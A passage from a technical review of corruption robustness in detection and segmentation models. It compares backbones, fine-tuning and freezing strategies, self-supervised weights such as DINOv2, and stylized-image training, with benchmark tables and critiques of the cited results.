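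In newer detectors too, attention in the head does not make up for an old backbone. DETR and its successors replace region proposals with a fixed set of learned queries. Each query uses attention to gather information from the feature grid and then outputs one box or none. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, detectors with such heads scored highest on clean images but, apart from a few with large Swin transformer backbones, were no more robust than other types. Three of them, DDQ-DETR, DINO and Co-DETR, did very poorly on corrupted images when they used a ResNet-50 backbone.

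Transformer backbones had an advantage in detection as well as segmentation. On corrupted images, detectors with transformer backbones clearly outperformed all the convolutional ones except ConvNeXt-B, which came close. The comparison uses each detector's score on its worst corruption at severity 3. Nearly all the detectors failed on a few corruptions that simulate motion blur and fog in three dimensions, so the scores are close together near the bottom of the scale. The benchmark's averages over all corruptions support the same conclusions, which makes the ranking more credible than it would be from the worst-case scores alone.

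The 2026 evidence on real-time detectors does not suggest that a DETR-type design is enough by itself to make a detector robust. In the tests by Becker and colleagues on corrupted COCO images, the performance of RT-DETR, which has a DETR-type head, declined in much the same way as that of the three YOLO detectors. The tests did not match the detectors for backbone or size, so small differences between the curves would mean little. In the pixelation tests by Pathak and colleagues, detectors with similar backbones were similarly robust, which again suggests that the backbone matters.

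### Is attention the cause?

A fair test of whether attention makes transformers robust should compare them with convolutional networks of the same generation. Xie and colleagues' results made attention a natural explanation, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* cites several papers that call transformers inherently more robust, but most of the comparisons behind this view set a recent transformer against a ResNet, a design from 2015.

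ConvNeXt is a convolutional network based on a ResNet. It adopts many of the design and training choices of transformers, but not attention. Guo and colleagues report that its base version is the same size as the base version of Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. Both have about 88 million parameters and need 15.4 billion operations per image.

| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Clean ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
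|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 87.8 | 83.4% | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 83.8% | 46.8 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 50.4 | 83.9% | 46.1 |

The convolutional network is much more robust than Swin-B, a transformer of the same size, and nearly as robust as a transformer designed for robustness. This suggests that attention is not the main cause of robustness.

These are classifiers, but the dense-prediction results are similar. For detection, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes six designs with both Swin and ConvNeXt backbones, including the one-stage detector RTMDet. ConvNeXt-B was roughly as robust as the transformers. The benchmark does not report the same for the smaller ConvNeXt-S, so this may not hold at every size.

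InternImage was the most robust segmentation model in the benchmark. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* counts it among the transformers, but its core operation is a deformable convolution, whose sampling points shift according to the image. It follows the general layout of a transformer without computing attention between tokens. Moving it to the convolutional group would remove much of the support for the claim that segmentation models need attention to be robust.

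Transformers also vary too much in robustness for attention alone to explain it. Swin-T and SETR differ by only 1.4 points on clean Cityscapes but by almost 16 on the corrupted version, where Swin-T's score of 47.3 is closer to that of DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 than to SETR's. Pretraining may account for some of this difference. Xie and colleagues note that SETR's backbone was pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which is larger than the ImageNet-1K used for SegFormer. Several of the strongest detectors in the benchmark, such as GLIP and MM Grounding DINO, were also trained on large sets of image-text pairs. SegFormer also combines attention with convolutions, which it uses in its overlapping patches and in every feed-forward block.

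There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the form of attention affects robustness within a transformer. Guo and colleagues changed only how attention gathers and spreads information, and this made four different transformers more robust on ImageNet-C. Their result doesn't show that attention is better than a modern convolution. The evidence favours recent backbones over ResNets, but gives no strong reason to reject ConvNeXt or InternImage if they suit the available hardware better.

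### Robustness at a given speed

Larger backbones are slower, and the last steps up in size add little accuracy for the extra computation. In Xie and colleagues' tests on full-resolution Cityscapes images, SegFormer-B0 processes about 15 frames per second and B5 only 2.5. Going from B3 to B5 increases computation by about half and adds 0.7 points on clean images.

Among small models, a modern design can be both faster and more robust. DeepLabv3+ with MobileNetV2, a backbone for phones and other small devices, runs at 8.4 frames per second in the same tests and scores 75.2 on clean images, against 76.2 for SegFormer-B0. On corrupted images, Kamann and Rother's version has an mPC of 31.8, about 17 points below B0. Even allowing for their weaker training, there is little reason to choose the older model. Halving the images' height and width lets SegFormer-B0 reach 48 frames per second but lowers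 its clean score by 4.3 points. Xie and colleagues tested that setting only on clean images, and shrinking removes detail from the small objects that corruption already damages most, so a builder would need to measure mPC at that size before relying on it.

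## Choosing pretrained weights: what survives fine-tuning

In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested whether the weights of a robust classifier make a good starting point. The robust weights still helped after fine-tuning, but less than a newer backbone with ordinary weights did.

### Robust ResNets against an ordinary transformer

Yamada and Otani compared four backbones, all pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Three were ResNet-50s: one trained normally, one with adversarial noise (ANT), and one with DeepAugment and AugMix together. The fourth was Swin-T, a small Swin transformer trained without any robustness method, which has 28 million parameters to a ResNet-50's 25 million. All four had a Mask R-CNN head for detection on COCO and an UperNet head for segmentation on ADE20K.

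In the first experiment, Yamada and Otani froze the backbone at its ImageNet weights and trained only the head. The table shows the drop (1 − rPC), the percentage of its clean score that each model lost. The last column is the mean over all fifteen corruptions, calculated from the group figures.

| Task | Frozen backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detection | ResNet-50, ordinary | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 29 |
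| | ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 24 |
| | ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 18 |
| | Swin-T, ordinary | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 21 |
| ADE20K segmentation | ResNet-50, ordinary | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29 |
| | ResNet-50, ANT | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 20 |
| | ResNet-50, DeepAugment + AugMix | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 | 18 |
| | Swin-T, ordinary | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 17 |

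Much of the classifier's robustness carries over when the backbone is frozen. On ADE20K, ANT, which trains on noise, cuts the performance drop under noise from 49.0% to 17.8% but leaves the drop under weather corruptions unchanged. DeepAugment with AugMix reduces the drop in every corruption group. Swin-T does about as well on ADE20K without any of this robustness training, and loses only 13.6% under noise.

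Yamada and Otani's formula averages over corruption types but not over severity levels, so their figures are comparable only with one another. They can't be compared directly with the much larger drops, about 50%, that Michaelis and colleagues measured for similar detectors on COCO-C.

Freezing the backbone lowers clean accuracy, so developers seldom do it. In the second experiment, Yamada and Otani therefore trained all the weights. Both robust ResNets still lost a smaller share of their score than the ordinary ResNet, but Swin-T lost the least in both tasks. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had been the most robust of the four, so the ranking of the classifiers did not predict the ranking of the detectors. The problem also occurs in classification. The robust weights did even worse on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, where the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most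 robust model after fine-tuning.

Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture is a stronger source of transferable robustness than the training methods they tested. They note that they compared only ResNet with Swin, and that comparison covers a single model size. They also fine-tuned Swin-T with its published settings but the ResNets mostly with a toolbox's defaults. Since ConvNeXt is more robust than Swin on ImageNet-C, the safest reading is that a modern backbone with ordinary weights beats a ResNet-50 with robust weights. They did not test a modern backbone with robust weights, which might well have beaten both.

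The amount of pretraining data also affected robustness. Larger Swin models generally lost a smaller share of their score on corrupted images, but Swin-Base did worse than the smaller Swin-Small on both clean and corrupted images when both were pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22K made Swin-Base more robust than Swin-Small.

### Does fine-tuning erase robustness?

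Yamada and Otani's explanation is that methods such as ANT and AugMix store robustness in the weights, and that gradient updates on clean images then overwrite it. The loss on clean images doesn't penalize the removal of features that matter only under corruption. Fine-tuning can't change the architecture, so robustness that comes from the architecture survives. The COCO results fit this account. With frozen backbones, the ResNet trained with DeepAugment and AugMix lost less than Swin-T (18% against 21%), but Swin-T lost less when all the weights were fine-tuned.

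A more direct test is to vary the learning rate, since a smaller one leaves the weights closer to where they started. Yamada and Otani used a ResNet-50 pretrained with PRIME. After standard fine-tuning, it scored 36.4 AP on clean COCO images and 28.3 on corrupted ones. On ADE20K, it scored 40.6 mIoU on clean images and 28.6 on corrupted ones. They then fine-tuned it at three learning rates, using the same amount of computation for each. The smaller the learning rate, the smaller the percentage drop from clean to corrupted images, as the explanation predicts. But smaller learning rates also lowered the clean scores, and on COCO they lowered the corrupted scores too, so the smaller drop there didn't mean better detection on corrupted images.

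The experiment also lacks an ordinary ResNet-50 as a control. If that model also showed a smaller drop at low learning rates, the cause would be incomplete training, not surviving robustness. Yamada and Otani say only that the result partially confirms their intuition.

Work on classifiers supports the general idea. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on one unusual version of ImageNet and tested them on others. Fine-tuning reduced robustness across the pretrained models. Models pretrained on the largest collections, such as the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, lost the most robustness, and after fine-tuning on small datasets they were less robust than models pretrained on less data.

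Fine-tuning on clean images does not always reduce robustness. Pathak and colleagues compared open-vocabulary detectors before and after fine-tuning on clean COCO images. RegionCLIP, which has a ResNet backbone, became more robust to synthetic noise on COCO, while FIBER-B, a transformer, hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the same photographs with LVIS labels had nearly the same effect, so the kind of image seems to matter more than the labels. RegionCLIP was probably not very good at COCO scenes to begin with, and in that case the gain from learning the task can outweigh any loss of robustness.

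Ordinary ImageNet weights may contribute little robustness. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models* (2021) found that pretraining did not improve robustness in instance segmentation, the task of outlining each object separately. Models that started from random weights and trained for longer were more robust than pretrained ones. The longer training could be the reason, and it takes far more compute than downloading weights.

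### Stylized ImageNet

Michaelis and colleagues tested whether training only the backbone on Stylized ImageNet, whose photographs are repainted with the textures of paintings, helps a detector. They fine-tuned Faster R-CNN on clean detection images from four sets of starting weights. The detectors had no feature pyramid, so their scores are lower than those of the Faster R-CNN models described earlier.

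| Pretraining | PASCAL VOC clean (AP50) | PASCAL-C (mPC) | COCO clean (AP) | COCO-C (mPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.9 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 15.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 75.1 | 48.2 | 29.8 | 15.3 |
| Both | 78.0 | 50.6 | 31.1 | 16.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 79.0 | 48.9 | 32.3 | 16.2 |

On COCO, pretraining on stylized images alone lowers both the clean and corrupted scores. Mixed pretraining raises the corrupted score by half a point but lowers the clean score by 0.7 points. Mixed pretraining followed by a further round on ordinary ImageNet (last row) gives the best clean and corrupted scores, though the 0.7-point gain in mPC is small.

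The benefit is much larger on PASCAL VOC, at 4.9 points for the mixed weights. PASCAL VOC is far smaller than COCO, so fine-tuning on it may change the weights less, which would fit Yamada and Otani's explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because the two datasets also differ in difficulty and in how strictly they score boxes. Michaelis and colleagues got larger gains on both datasets by stylizing the detection images themselves.

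### Adversarially pretrained ResNets

Hadi Salman and colleagues released a set of adversarially trained ImageNet ResNets. Their paper, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), reports that such backbones generally improve detection and instance segmentation on clean images. The best robust backbone beat the ordinary one from the same source on every task. The paper does not show that these detectors also withstand corrupted images.

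Yamada and Otani fine-tuned four of the released ResNet-50s, trained with $\epsilon$, the limit on the size of the adversarial changes, set to 0.1, 1, 3 or 5, and added the corruptions. As classifiers, the networks got worse on both clean ImageNet and ImageNet-C as $\epsilon$ grew, so the one with $\epsilon=0.1$ was the most robust to corruption. After transfer to COCO and ADE20K, that network's scores dropped the most under corruption. The networks with larger $\epsilon$ kept a larger share of their scores but started from lower clean scores.

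Yamada and Otani conclude from this that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness transfer. The reversal is a reason not to pick weights by their ImageNet-C score. It is less clear that adversarial pretraining is useless, because three of the four networks kept more of their clean performance than the weakest one. A comparison of percentage drops can't show whether any of them scores higher on corrupted images in absolute terms than an ordinary ResNet-50, which is what a builder needs to know.

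The two papers also seem to disagree about clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues found that it rises with robust backbones when they compared ordinary weights with the best of several robust versions. Yamada and Otani looked at the trend across $\epsilon$ and found that it falls as $\epsilon$ increases. They could both be right if a little adversarial training improves clean accuracy but too much reduces it.

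### Robustness lost during pretraining

Some robustness may be lost before fine-tuning begins. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed a ResNet-18 classifier through training and compared its features for clean and corrupted images. In the first layers, the two sets of features were most similar early on and became less similar as training continued, but the deeper layers showed no such decline. In a separate test on ResNet-50, methods such as AugMix improved robustness almost entirely in the deeper layers.

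Yang and colleagues propose two ways to keep the early state. Early-phase stabilization stops updating the shallow layers after an early epoch, while the deeper layers go on training. Asymmetric weight reversion saves a copy of the shallow weights $\theta_s$ at an early epoch $t_{\text{early}}$ and puts it back at a later epoch $\tau$:

$$\theta_s^{(\tau)} \leftarrow \theta_s^{(t_{\text{early}})}, \qquad t_{\text{early}} < \tau$$

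From then on, the shallow layers train with a much smaller learning rate, and the deeper ones adjust to them. Neither method adds parameters. For a ResNet-50, stabilization raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and reversion raised it to 43.1%. However, adding reversion to AugMix lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 76.1% to 74.1%.

Yang and colleagues then transferred the backbones to detection and segmentation. Each pair of scores below gives the score on clean images, then the score on corrupted ones.

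| Model | Dataset and score | Ordinary training | With their method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | COCO, AP | 37.6 / 17.5 | 37.0 / 17.9 | −0.6 / +0.4 |
| YOLOv5 | COCO, AP | 39.8 / 19.9 | 37.9 / 24.3 | −1.9 / +4.4 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ADE20K, mIoU | 42.1 / 21.3 | 41.0 / 22.0 | −1.1 / +0.7 |
| GCNet | ADE20K, mIoU | 40.3 / 19.9 | 39.0 / 20.7 | −1.3 / +0.8 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes (segmentation), mIoU | 78.6 / 36.2 | 78.3 / 39.9 | −0.3 / +3.7 |
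| GCNet | Cityscapes (segmentation), mIoU | 76.8 / 33.1 | 76.8 / 36.2 | 0.0 / +3.1 |

For Faster R-CNN and for both models on ADE20K, the method lowers scores on clean images more than it raises them on corrupted ones. On Cityscapes, it adds three to four points on corrupted images with almost no loss on clean ones, but this gain hardly shows up in real bad weather. On ACDC, the average rose by 0.1 points for DeepLabv3+ and 0.7 for GCNet, and both models got slightly worse in rain.

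Yang and colleagues stopped training the shallow layers of a ResNet-18 at different epochs, from 0 to 40, and found that robustness declined slightly the later they stopped. This supports the claim that long training of the shallow layers does harm. But at epoch 0 those layers still hold random weights, so the result also weakens the explanation for the method by making it doubtful that early training gives them anything especially robust.

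### Self-supervised backbones and the BRAVO challenge

Most of the backbones discussed so far learned by classifying labelled photographs. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained by self-supervision, without labels, on a large curated image collection. It has become a common starting point for segmentation models that must work in unfamiliar conditions.

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested such models on street scenes. In its first track, teams could train only on Cityscapes. The test images came from six sets, including ACDC and versions of Cityscapes with artificial raindrops on the lens, light flares or replaced backgrounds. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman won the track with a simple design, described in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024). They attached a single linear layer to DINOv2 and fine-tuned the whole network, with a learning rate ten times smaller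 for the backbone than for the head.

They also fine-tuned a small ViT from DINOv2 weights and from weights trained on ImageNet-1K labels. The table gives mIoU averaged over all the test sets except SMIYC, which contains images of unusual objects on the road. It also gives the BRAVO index, which decided the ranking and rewards well-calibrated confidence and the ability to flag unknown objects as well as mIoU. The three largest ViTs have about 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters.

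| Backbone and head | Pretraining | mIoU | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, linear | ImageNet-1K labels (DeiT III) | 44.9 | 54.1 |
| ViT-S, linear | DINOv2 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| ViT-B, linear | DINOv2 | 71.7 | 75.5 |
| ViT-L, linear | DINOv2 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| ViT-g, linear | DINOv2 | 77.6 | 76.1 |
| ViT-g, Mask2Former | DINOv2 | 78.2 | 64.5 |
| SegFormer-B5 | ImageNet-1K labels | 67.4 | 47.1 |

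Switching the small ViT from ImageNet-1K to DINOv2 pretraining adds 21.6 points of mIoU, far more than the weights of any robust classifier added in the experiments above. Not all of this gain comes from better robustness. The ImageNet-1K model may also be worse at segmenting clean images, which the challenge can't measure because it has no clean test set. Its score is low even compared with SegFormer-B5, which also started from ImageNet-1K. A plain ViT with a linear head probably depends more on good pretraining than a backbone designed for segmentation does. Still, the small DINOv2 model nearly matches the much larger SegFormer-B5.

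In *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) call it surprising that a linear head beat more elaborate ones by a wide margin. It did so on the challenge's index, but the Mask2Former head had the highest mIoU in the table and ranked lower because its confidence scores were less reliable. Someone who needs only the most accurate labels would rank the Mask2Former head above the linear one.

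The challenge's second track allowed training on several street datasets, and its best entry scored 62.6 on the index, against 77.9 for the winner of the first track. Vu and colleagues infer that pretraining matters more than extra street data. The two entries came from different teams and used different backbones, so the gap doesn't show that extra data wouldn't help a DINOv2 model.

These results seem to conflict with Hwang's finding that models pretrained on the most data lose the most robustness when fine-tuned on a small dataset. Kerssies and colleagues trained every weight on Cityscapes, which is small. Their reduced learning rate may have protected the backbone, and they report that it gave better results in practice. DINOv2 learns from images alone, whereas LAION-2B pairs images with captions, so the two findings concern different kinds of pretraining as well as different tasks.

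### Freezing the backbone or tuning a small part of it

One way to keep fine-tuning from erasing robustness is to freeze the backbone. This lowers clean accuracy too much with a ResNet-50, but it may not with a much stronger backbone. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a seven-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2 and attached a 100-million-parameter detection head to the frozen model. The detector scored 65.6 AP on COCO, about level with the best fully fine-tuned systems in the comparison (65.4 and 65.3). On COCO-O, which shows the same classes under six kinds of shift such as sketches, cartoons and bad weather, it scored 66.4, while those two systems scored 63.7 and 64.0.

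A frozen backbone can match full fine-tuning on clean images and do better on unfamiliar ones. However, the experiment did not include a fully fine-tuned DINOv3 detector, and the frozen backbone is several times larger than the others tested, so the advantage could come from the weights rather than from freezing them. COCO-O also contains no sensor noise or compression. For those, the closest evidence comes from classification. With a linear classifier on frozen features, DINOv3 had an ImageNet-C error of 19.6, compared with 24.1 for DINOv2, and clean accuracy of 88.4% compared with 87.3%. Freezing reduces the compute needed for training, but the camera's computer must still run all seven billion parameters on every image.

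Rein, a method from Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, lies between freezing and full fine-tuning. It leaves the backbone's weights fixed and inserts a small trainable correction between its layers. Each layer $i$ gets a set of learned tokens $T_i$. The method compares the features $f_i$ of every image patch with these tokens, builds a correction $\Delta f_i$ from the best matches, and passes the corrected features to the next layer $L_{i+1}$:

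$$S_i=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_iT_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right),\qquad \Delta f_i=\big(S_i\,\phi(T_i)+f_i\big)W+b,\qquad f_{i+1}=L_{i+1}(f_i+\Delta f_i)$$

Here $c$ is the length of a feature vector, $\phi$ is a small learned layer, and $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters that all layers share. The sum over tokens leaves out the first token, so when a patch's features need no correction, its weight can go to that token without affecting the sum. For a backbone of 304 million parameters, Rein trains about three million, or 1%.

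Wei and colleagues trained on GTAV, a set of street scenes from a video game, and tested on real street photographs from Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. This tests robustness to a change of image style rather than to corruption, but it compares full fine-tuning, freezing and Rein on the same backbones. The scores are mIoU averaged over the three test sets.

| Backbone | What it learned from | Full fine-tuning | Frozen | Rein |
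|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | images with captions | 51.1 | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| MAE | restoring hidden parts of images | 54.2 | 43.0 | 54.3 |
| SAM | segmentation masks | 56.9 | 54.2 | 57.9 |
| EVA02 | hidden parts of images, with CLIP features | 60.9 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 61.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |

Freezing beats full fine-tuning only for CLIP, and it does far worse for MAE. Rein scores highest in every row, though by only 0.1 for MAE. Freezing helps with some classes and hurts with others. On Cityscapes, the frozen DINOv2 model scored 55.2 on pavements and the fully fine-tuned one 44.5, which Wei and colleagues see as a sign that fine-tuning loses knowledge from pretraining. But on trains, the frozen model scored 47.7 and the fine-tuned one 81.0.

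In the training curves, full fine-tuning reached the lowest loss on the game images but scored lower than Rein on the real ones, which supports Wei and colleagues' view that it overfits. Training fewer parameters isn't enough by itself to beat full fine-tuning, though. LoRA, which adds a low-rank trainable correction to the weight matrices, trained even fewer parameters than Rein. It scored 62.7 with DINOv2, better than full fine-tuning, but only 55.5 with EVA02, well below full fine-tuning.

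Results from other fields are similarly mixed. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), models marked the manipulated parts of photographs. LoRA beat full fine-tuning at every backbone size, but the gap in average F1, a score from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.074 with the weakest backbone to 0.011 with the strongest. The largest LoRA model also led under every type of image perturbation. In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026), by contrast, DINOv3 weights had a clear advantage over ImageNet weights in segmenting photographs of factory defects only after full fine-tuning. With frozen backbones, they had little or no advantage. Those scores are for clean images, but they suggest that freezing suits street scenes and everyday photographs better than images unlike anything in the pretraining data.

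For classifiers, the tuning method may matter less than these comparisons imply. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six datasets and found that robustness to unfamiliar data closely tracked accuracy. In the segmentation results above, however, the model that fits its training images best is not the one that does best on other images.

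Wei and colleagues also trained Rein with DINOv2 on Cityscapes. They tested it on photos taken in bad weather and on the segmentation version of Cityscapes-C, at the highest severity only, and compared it with HGFormer, a segmentation model designed to generalise to new conditions.

| Test (mIoU) | HGFormer | DINOv2 with Rein |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, all conditions | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| ACDC, night | 52.7 | 70.6 |
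| Cityscapes-C, all 16 corruptions | 59.4 | 60.0 |
| JPEG compression | 53.6 | 68.8 |
| Snow | 55.4 | 63.8 |
| Impulse noise | 35.7 | 23.0 |
| Shot noise | 32.9 | 13.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 6.2 |

DINOv2 with Rein leads by ten points in real weather and 18 at night, but the two models score nearly the same on the synthetic average because the DINOv2 model fails almost completely under strong noise. Kamann and Rother's scoring leaves out the two harshest noise levels and would have hidden much of this failure. A large self-supervised backbone is an excellent starting point for a camera that has to work in rain and darkness. If the camera's sensor is noisy, the fine-tuning images or the training method will have to supply the robustness that the weights lack.

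## Training on stylized images

Training on stylized images can add some robustness when the starting weights lack it. Michaelis and colleagues repainted the detection training images in the same way as Stylized ImageNet, which helped more than pretraining the backbone on Stylized ImageNet. Repainting the training images raised mPC by 7.6 points on PASCAL-C and 2.2 on COCO-C, compared with 4.9 and 0.5 for pretraining, though the detectors in the two experiments differed slightly.

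### How AdaIN repaints an image

Most of this work uses adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a style-transfer method that Xun Huang and Serge Belongie published in 2017. It passes a photograph $c$ and a painting $s$ through a fixed encoder $f$, made of the first layers of the ImageNet classifier VGG-19. The encoder turns each picture into a stack of feature grids, or channels, each of which responds to a local pattern such as a fine stripe or a patch of one colour.

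For every channel, AdaIN computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions in the picture. It then shifts and stretches the photograph's channel until both values match the painting's:

$$z=\sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c)-\mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))}+\mu(f(s))$$

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the photograph, but mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the painting. A position with the value 3 in the photograph becomes $3\times(3-2)/1+5=8$, which is still one standard deviation above the mean. The means and standard deviations measure how strongly each local pattern appears in the painting, but not where, so the photograph takes on the painting's brushwork and colours without its figures.

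A decoder $g$ turns the altered features $z$ back into an image. Its training loss has two parts, which keep the content of the photograph and the statistics of the painting:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|f(g(z))-z\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{l}\Big(\|\mu(\phi_l(g(z)))-\mu(\phi_l(s))\|_2^2+\|\sigma(\phi_l(g(z)))-\sigma(\phi_l(s))\|_2^2\Big)$$

Here $\phi_l$ is the output of encoder layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the style. After this training, one decoder works for any painting.

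Boxes and masks remain valid because AdaIN changes the values in each feature grid but never moves them. A car in the lower left of the photograph is still there after repainting, with the same outline. However, the decoder may not restore fine detail exactly. To preserve shapes, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues enlarged their smaller images to 1440 by 1440 pixels before repainting and shrank them to 480 by 480 for training (*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, 2025).

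Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, adjust the strength of the effect by passing the mixture $(1-\alpha)f(c)+\alpha z$ to the decoder. At $\alpha=0$ the decoder reconstructs the photograph, and at $\alpha=1$ it applies the style fully. Michaelis and colleagues used full strength and drew a random painting for each image from Painter by Numbers, a collection of about 79,000 paintings from a Kaggle competition.

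### Replacing the originals or adding to them

Michaelis and colleagues trained the same Faster R-CNN on three versions of each dataset. The standard version contains the original images, the stylized version contains only repainted ones, and the combined version contains both. Each cell shows the clean score followed by the mPC.

| Dataset and score | Standard | Stylized | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
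| PASCAL VOC, AP50 | 80.5 / 48.6 | 68.0 / 50.0 | 80.4 / 56.2 |
| COCO, AP | 36.3 / 18.2 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 34.6 / 20.4 |
| Cityscapes (detection), AP | 36.4 / 12.2 | 28.5 / 14.7 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

Replacing the original training images with stylized ones is a bad idea. On COCO, it lowers the score by 14.8 points on clean images and also lowers it on corrupted ones, because the detector never sees ordinary photographs during training.

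Combined training gives the highest mPC on all three datasets, but the loss in clean AP varies. On Cityscapes, mPC rises by 5.0 points and clean AP falls by 0.1. On COCO, mPC rises by 2.2 points and clean AP falls by 1.7, and whether that is a good trade depends on how often the camera will produce corrupted images. For comparison, replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-101 raised both COCO scores by about five points, but the larger backbone needs more computation on every image.

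The combined set is also twice as large as the standard one, so the detector takes twice as many training steps for the same number of passes through the data. This longer training may account for part of the gain, because none of the three versions controls for it.

### Real weather, night and simulated fog

The same three training methods gave much smaller improvements on photographs of real weather. Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors on BDD100K driving scenes from clear weather or daytime and tested them on the other conditions. They also tested their Cityscapes detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog at three densities to Cityscapes images. All scores are AP.

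| Test images | Standard | Stylized | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| Cityscapes, no fog | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, light | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, medium | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
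| Foggy Cityscapes, dense | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

Combined training adds 7.5 points in dense simulated fog. The detector trained only on stylized images also beats the standard one in this fog, although it scores eight points lower in clear conditions. Combined training adds about half a point in real rain and snow and one point at night, when the combined detector still scores 7.5 points below its daytime result.

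Combined training helped in every condition and helped more in harder ones, as Michaelis and colleagues emphasise, but the large gains all come from simulated fog. A second training run might not reproduce a gain as small as half a point. The mild weather in BDD100K leaves little room for improvement in rain, but it doesn't explain the night result, where the standard detector loses 8.5 points and stylization recovers only one of them.

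### Painting-by-Numbers

Segmentation datasets already contain texture-free pictures of every scene, namely their label maps. Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, give each class in a label map a random colour and blend the result with the photograph:

$$I_{\text{blended}}=\alpha\,I_{\text{painted}}+(1-\alpha)\,I_{\text{original}}$$

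At $\alpha=0.9$, a car appears as a flat patch of colour, such as purple, with its real paintwork and windows visible at a tenth of their contrast. The method changes exactly half the images in each batch. It draws a new $\alpha$ for each changed image, between 0.70 and 0.99 for ResNet-50 and Xception-41 and between 0.50 and 0.99 for the other three backbones. It needs no paintings or style-transfer network, and it lengthens training by 2.5%.

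Two failed variants help explain the design. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the model did well on photographs and painted maps but became no more robust to corruption. Kamann and colleagues suspect that it learned two separate tasks, and that some real texture must remain to connect them. Painting each class in its average real colour didn't help either, because the model could then learn that colour.

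The table shows DeepLabv3+ with two of the five backbones on the segmentation version of Cityscapes-C. The noise scores leave out the harshest severity levels. The last row is the mean over all sixteen corruptions, calculated from the individual scores.

| Test images (mIoU) | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, painted | Xception-41, ordinary | Xception-41, painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6 | 76.1 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
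| Gaussian noise | 10.7 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 46.9 |
| Contrast | 52.7 | 64.2 | 56.9 | 60.2 |
| Fog | 56.2 | 61.0 | 57.6 | 65.7 |
| Defocus blur | 55.2 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| Snow | 12.9 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| JPEG compression | 23.4 | 21.3 | 38.5 | 15.7 |
| Mean of 16 corruptions | 37.1 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 50.8 |

ResNet-50 gains 8.9 points on average but loses half a point on clean images. Three of the five backbones improve slightly on clean images. Across all backbones and corruptions, the version trained on stylized images does better in 74% of the comparisons.

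Kamann and colleagues describe the losses as mostly marginal, which is fair for ResNet-50, which drops about two points under JPEG compression and snow, but not for Xception-41, which loses 22.8 points under JPEG compression. All five backbones get worse under JPEG compression. Kamann and colleagues explain that compression damages the real outlines of objects and adds false ones, which causes errors in a model that has learned to rely on outlines.

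Kamann and colleagues chose the blending range by testing on Gaussian noise, one of the sixteen corruptions, which gave the noise results an advantage over the others. The 25-point gain under Gaussian noise is therefore partly a result of this tuning, and the related kinds of noise probably benefited too.

### Several styles in one image

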